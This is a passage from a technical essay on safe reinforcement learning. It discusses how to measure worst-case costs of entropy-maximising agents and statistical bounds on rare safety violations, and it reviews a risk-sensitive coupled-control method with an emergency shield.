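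The idea of safe, successful episodes carries over well when the objective is the entropy of single episodes. In the environment with 100 states, an episode that avoids the hazards scores 4.467 nats out of a possible 4.605, so safe episodes with high coverage are always available. When the objective is the entropy of the average occupancy, the frequency of such episodes is a poor guide to the cost of the worst ones. Nine in ten of the concentrated policy's episodes are safe and cover the safe states almost evenly, but the remaining tenth have a cost of 100 each.

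No published study appears to have measured the cost of the worst episodes for agents that maximise state entropy. CEM's results are averages per epoch, and Wolf and colleagues judged each saved PGP policy by its average cost. The missing experiment would be simple:

1. Train CEM and PGP agents under the same expected-cost budget, with at least ten runs each. For comparison, train agents on single-episode entropy and on a task reward, and tune them to the same average cost.
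2. Fix each policy and run it for at least 1,000 episodes, keeping its random choices. Tetteh and Fleming used the policy's mean action in their tests, which could remove much of the coverage of an agent that explores through randomness.
3. Record the cost of every episode, the states it visited and whether it ended in a state the agent could not leave.
4. Compare the share of all cost in the worst tenth of episodes between agents with similar average cost and state entropy.

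Only measurement can determine which pattern a given algorithm tends to learn. A share near 10% would mean that entropy maximisers tend to spread hazardous steps evenly, like the spread policy, while one near 100% would mean that training leads to the concentrated policy's pattern.

### How much a clean test proves

Even a good test can miss rare violations. If a policy violates a limit in a share p of episodes, the probability of no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

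p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound never reaches zero, so no number of episodes without a violation can establish that a policy is safe with probability one, though a single violation disproves it. Castellano and colleagues rely on this asymmetry in their learner, which discards an action the first time it causes damage but never certifies one as harmless.

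A test with no observed cost can also leave much uncertainty about a policy's true cost. Suppose a HalfCheetah policy has zero cost in all 100 test episodes, each of which could cost up to 1,000 (one per step). At 95% confidence, these results cannot rule out that the policy costs 1,000 in 2.95% of episodes, which would give an average cost of 29.5 and a CVaR of 295. It would take 119 zero-cost episodes to show that the average is at most 25, and about 1,200 to show the same for CVaR. A robot that speeds at every step of some episodes and at no step of the others may be implausible, but ruling it out requires knowledge of the robot beyond the test results.

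A confidence interval based only on the sample variance would miss this possibility. All 100 costs are equal, so the variance is zero and the interval could shrink to a single point. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a valid bound needs an extra term even at zero variance, by comparing two cost distributions that can produce the same constant sample. The proof uses 1 − δ^(1/n), which equals the upper bound above when δ = 0.05.

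The number of training runs matters too. If three runs out of three produce a tail-safe policy, up to 63% of future runs could still fail to do so, by the same formula with n = 3. Pooling test episodes does not solve this, because it only bounds the policies' average violation probability. With 100 clean episodes from each of three policies, that bound is about 1%, but one policy could still have a violation probability of nearly 3%.

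Choosing a policy by its test results makes those results even weaker evidence that it is safe. If a designer tests 20 policies that each violate the limit in 3% of episodes, there is a 62% chance that at least one completes a 100-episode test with no violations. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

A similar problem arises when there are many kinds of accident. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study how common an event can be if a sample has not contained it. Suppose a designer lists ten kinds of accident, runs 100 episodes and observes six of them. Applying the 3% bound to each of the other four would be too optimistic, because the designer singled them out after seeing that the test had missed them. With M kinds on the list, a bound that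 covers all the unseen ones at once is

ln(M/0.05)/n,

or 5.3% in this example. M has to be the full ten, since counting only the four unseen kinds would again be too optimistic. If there is no limit on the number of kinds, Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound can be fixed in advance, although they derive bounds that depend on the observed data.

A coverage-seeking agent's worst episodes may be very rare by design. Under a penalty of 5, an optimal agent can spend one episode in 1,337 entirely among the hazards. A 100-episode test would miss this behaviour 93% of the time, and a 3,000-episode test would miss it about 11% of the time.

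### A violation probability calculated from a model

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) report a violation probability of exactly zero in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*. They calculated it by following every possible outcome through a finite model for up to 60 decisions. Counting violations in sampled episodes could not have shown that the probability was exactly zero.

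Their method trains two controllers together. The regular controller minimises the average task cost. The emergency controller tries to keep the agent in the safe set by maximising

λ = lim (1/n) · ln P(the agent stays safe for n steps), as n grows.

λ is about −0.01 if the probability of survival falls by 1% per step in the long run, and 0 if the agent can stay safe forever with certainty. The emergency controller is designed for the worst action the regular controller could take, so safety does not depend on which action the regular controller takes.

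Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's estimates converge with probability one. If every safe state has an emergency action that keeps the agent safe whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy never leaves the safe set. The guarantee does not cover exploration during training or the policy after a finite amount of training.

Lin and colleagues tested the method in a 5 by 5 grid with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal, and in a simplified driving task with 169 safe states and one unsafe state. They trained each method 100 times per task. In both tasks, the method's trained policies had zero violation probability and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. Two competing methods, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often. Lin and colleagues describe the violation probabilities of these two methods as high, but show them only in a chart,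 without figures.

At each step, the emergency controller chooses between a normal mode and a shield that blocks every move into a hazard. The shield is safe by construction, so the comparison is easier than it may appear, because it tests whether an agent learns to use the shield. The competing methods had the same shield and failed to use it reliably, so the difference between the methods is real. However, the result does not show that the new method can discover safe behaviour without a shield.

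The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other without leaving the safe set, whatever policies the two controllers follow. The driving task breaks this assumption, as does a building divided by a hazardous doorway. The theory further assumes that no action is certain to lead to a hazard, which rules out a cliff edge where one step always causes a fall. For the driving task, the zero applies only to the simplified model, where every decision starts from one of a fixed set of positions, headings and speeds.

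The emergency controller's guarantee does not depend on the regular controller's objective, so a coverage-seeking agent could replace the regular controller without weakening the guarantee. The regular controller's learning rule would have to change, however, because state entropy is not a sum of costs. In the 5 by 5 grid, the agent could cover at most the 22 safe cells, which would limit its entropy to ln 22 = 3.09 nats, compared with ln 25 = 3.22 nats for the whole grid.
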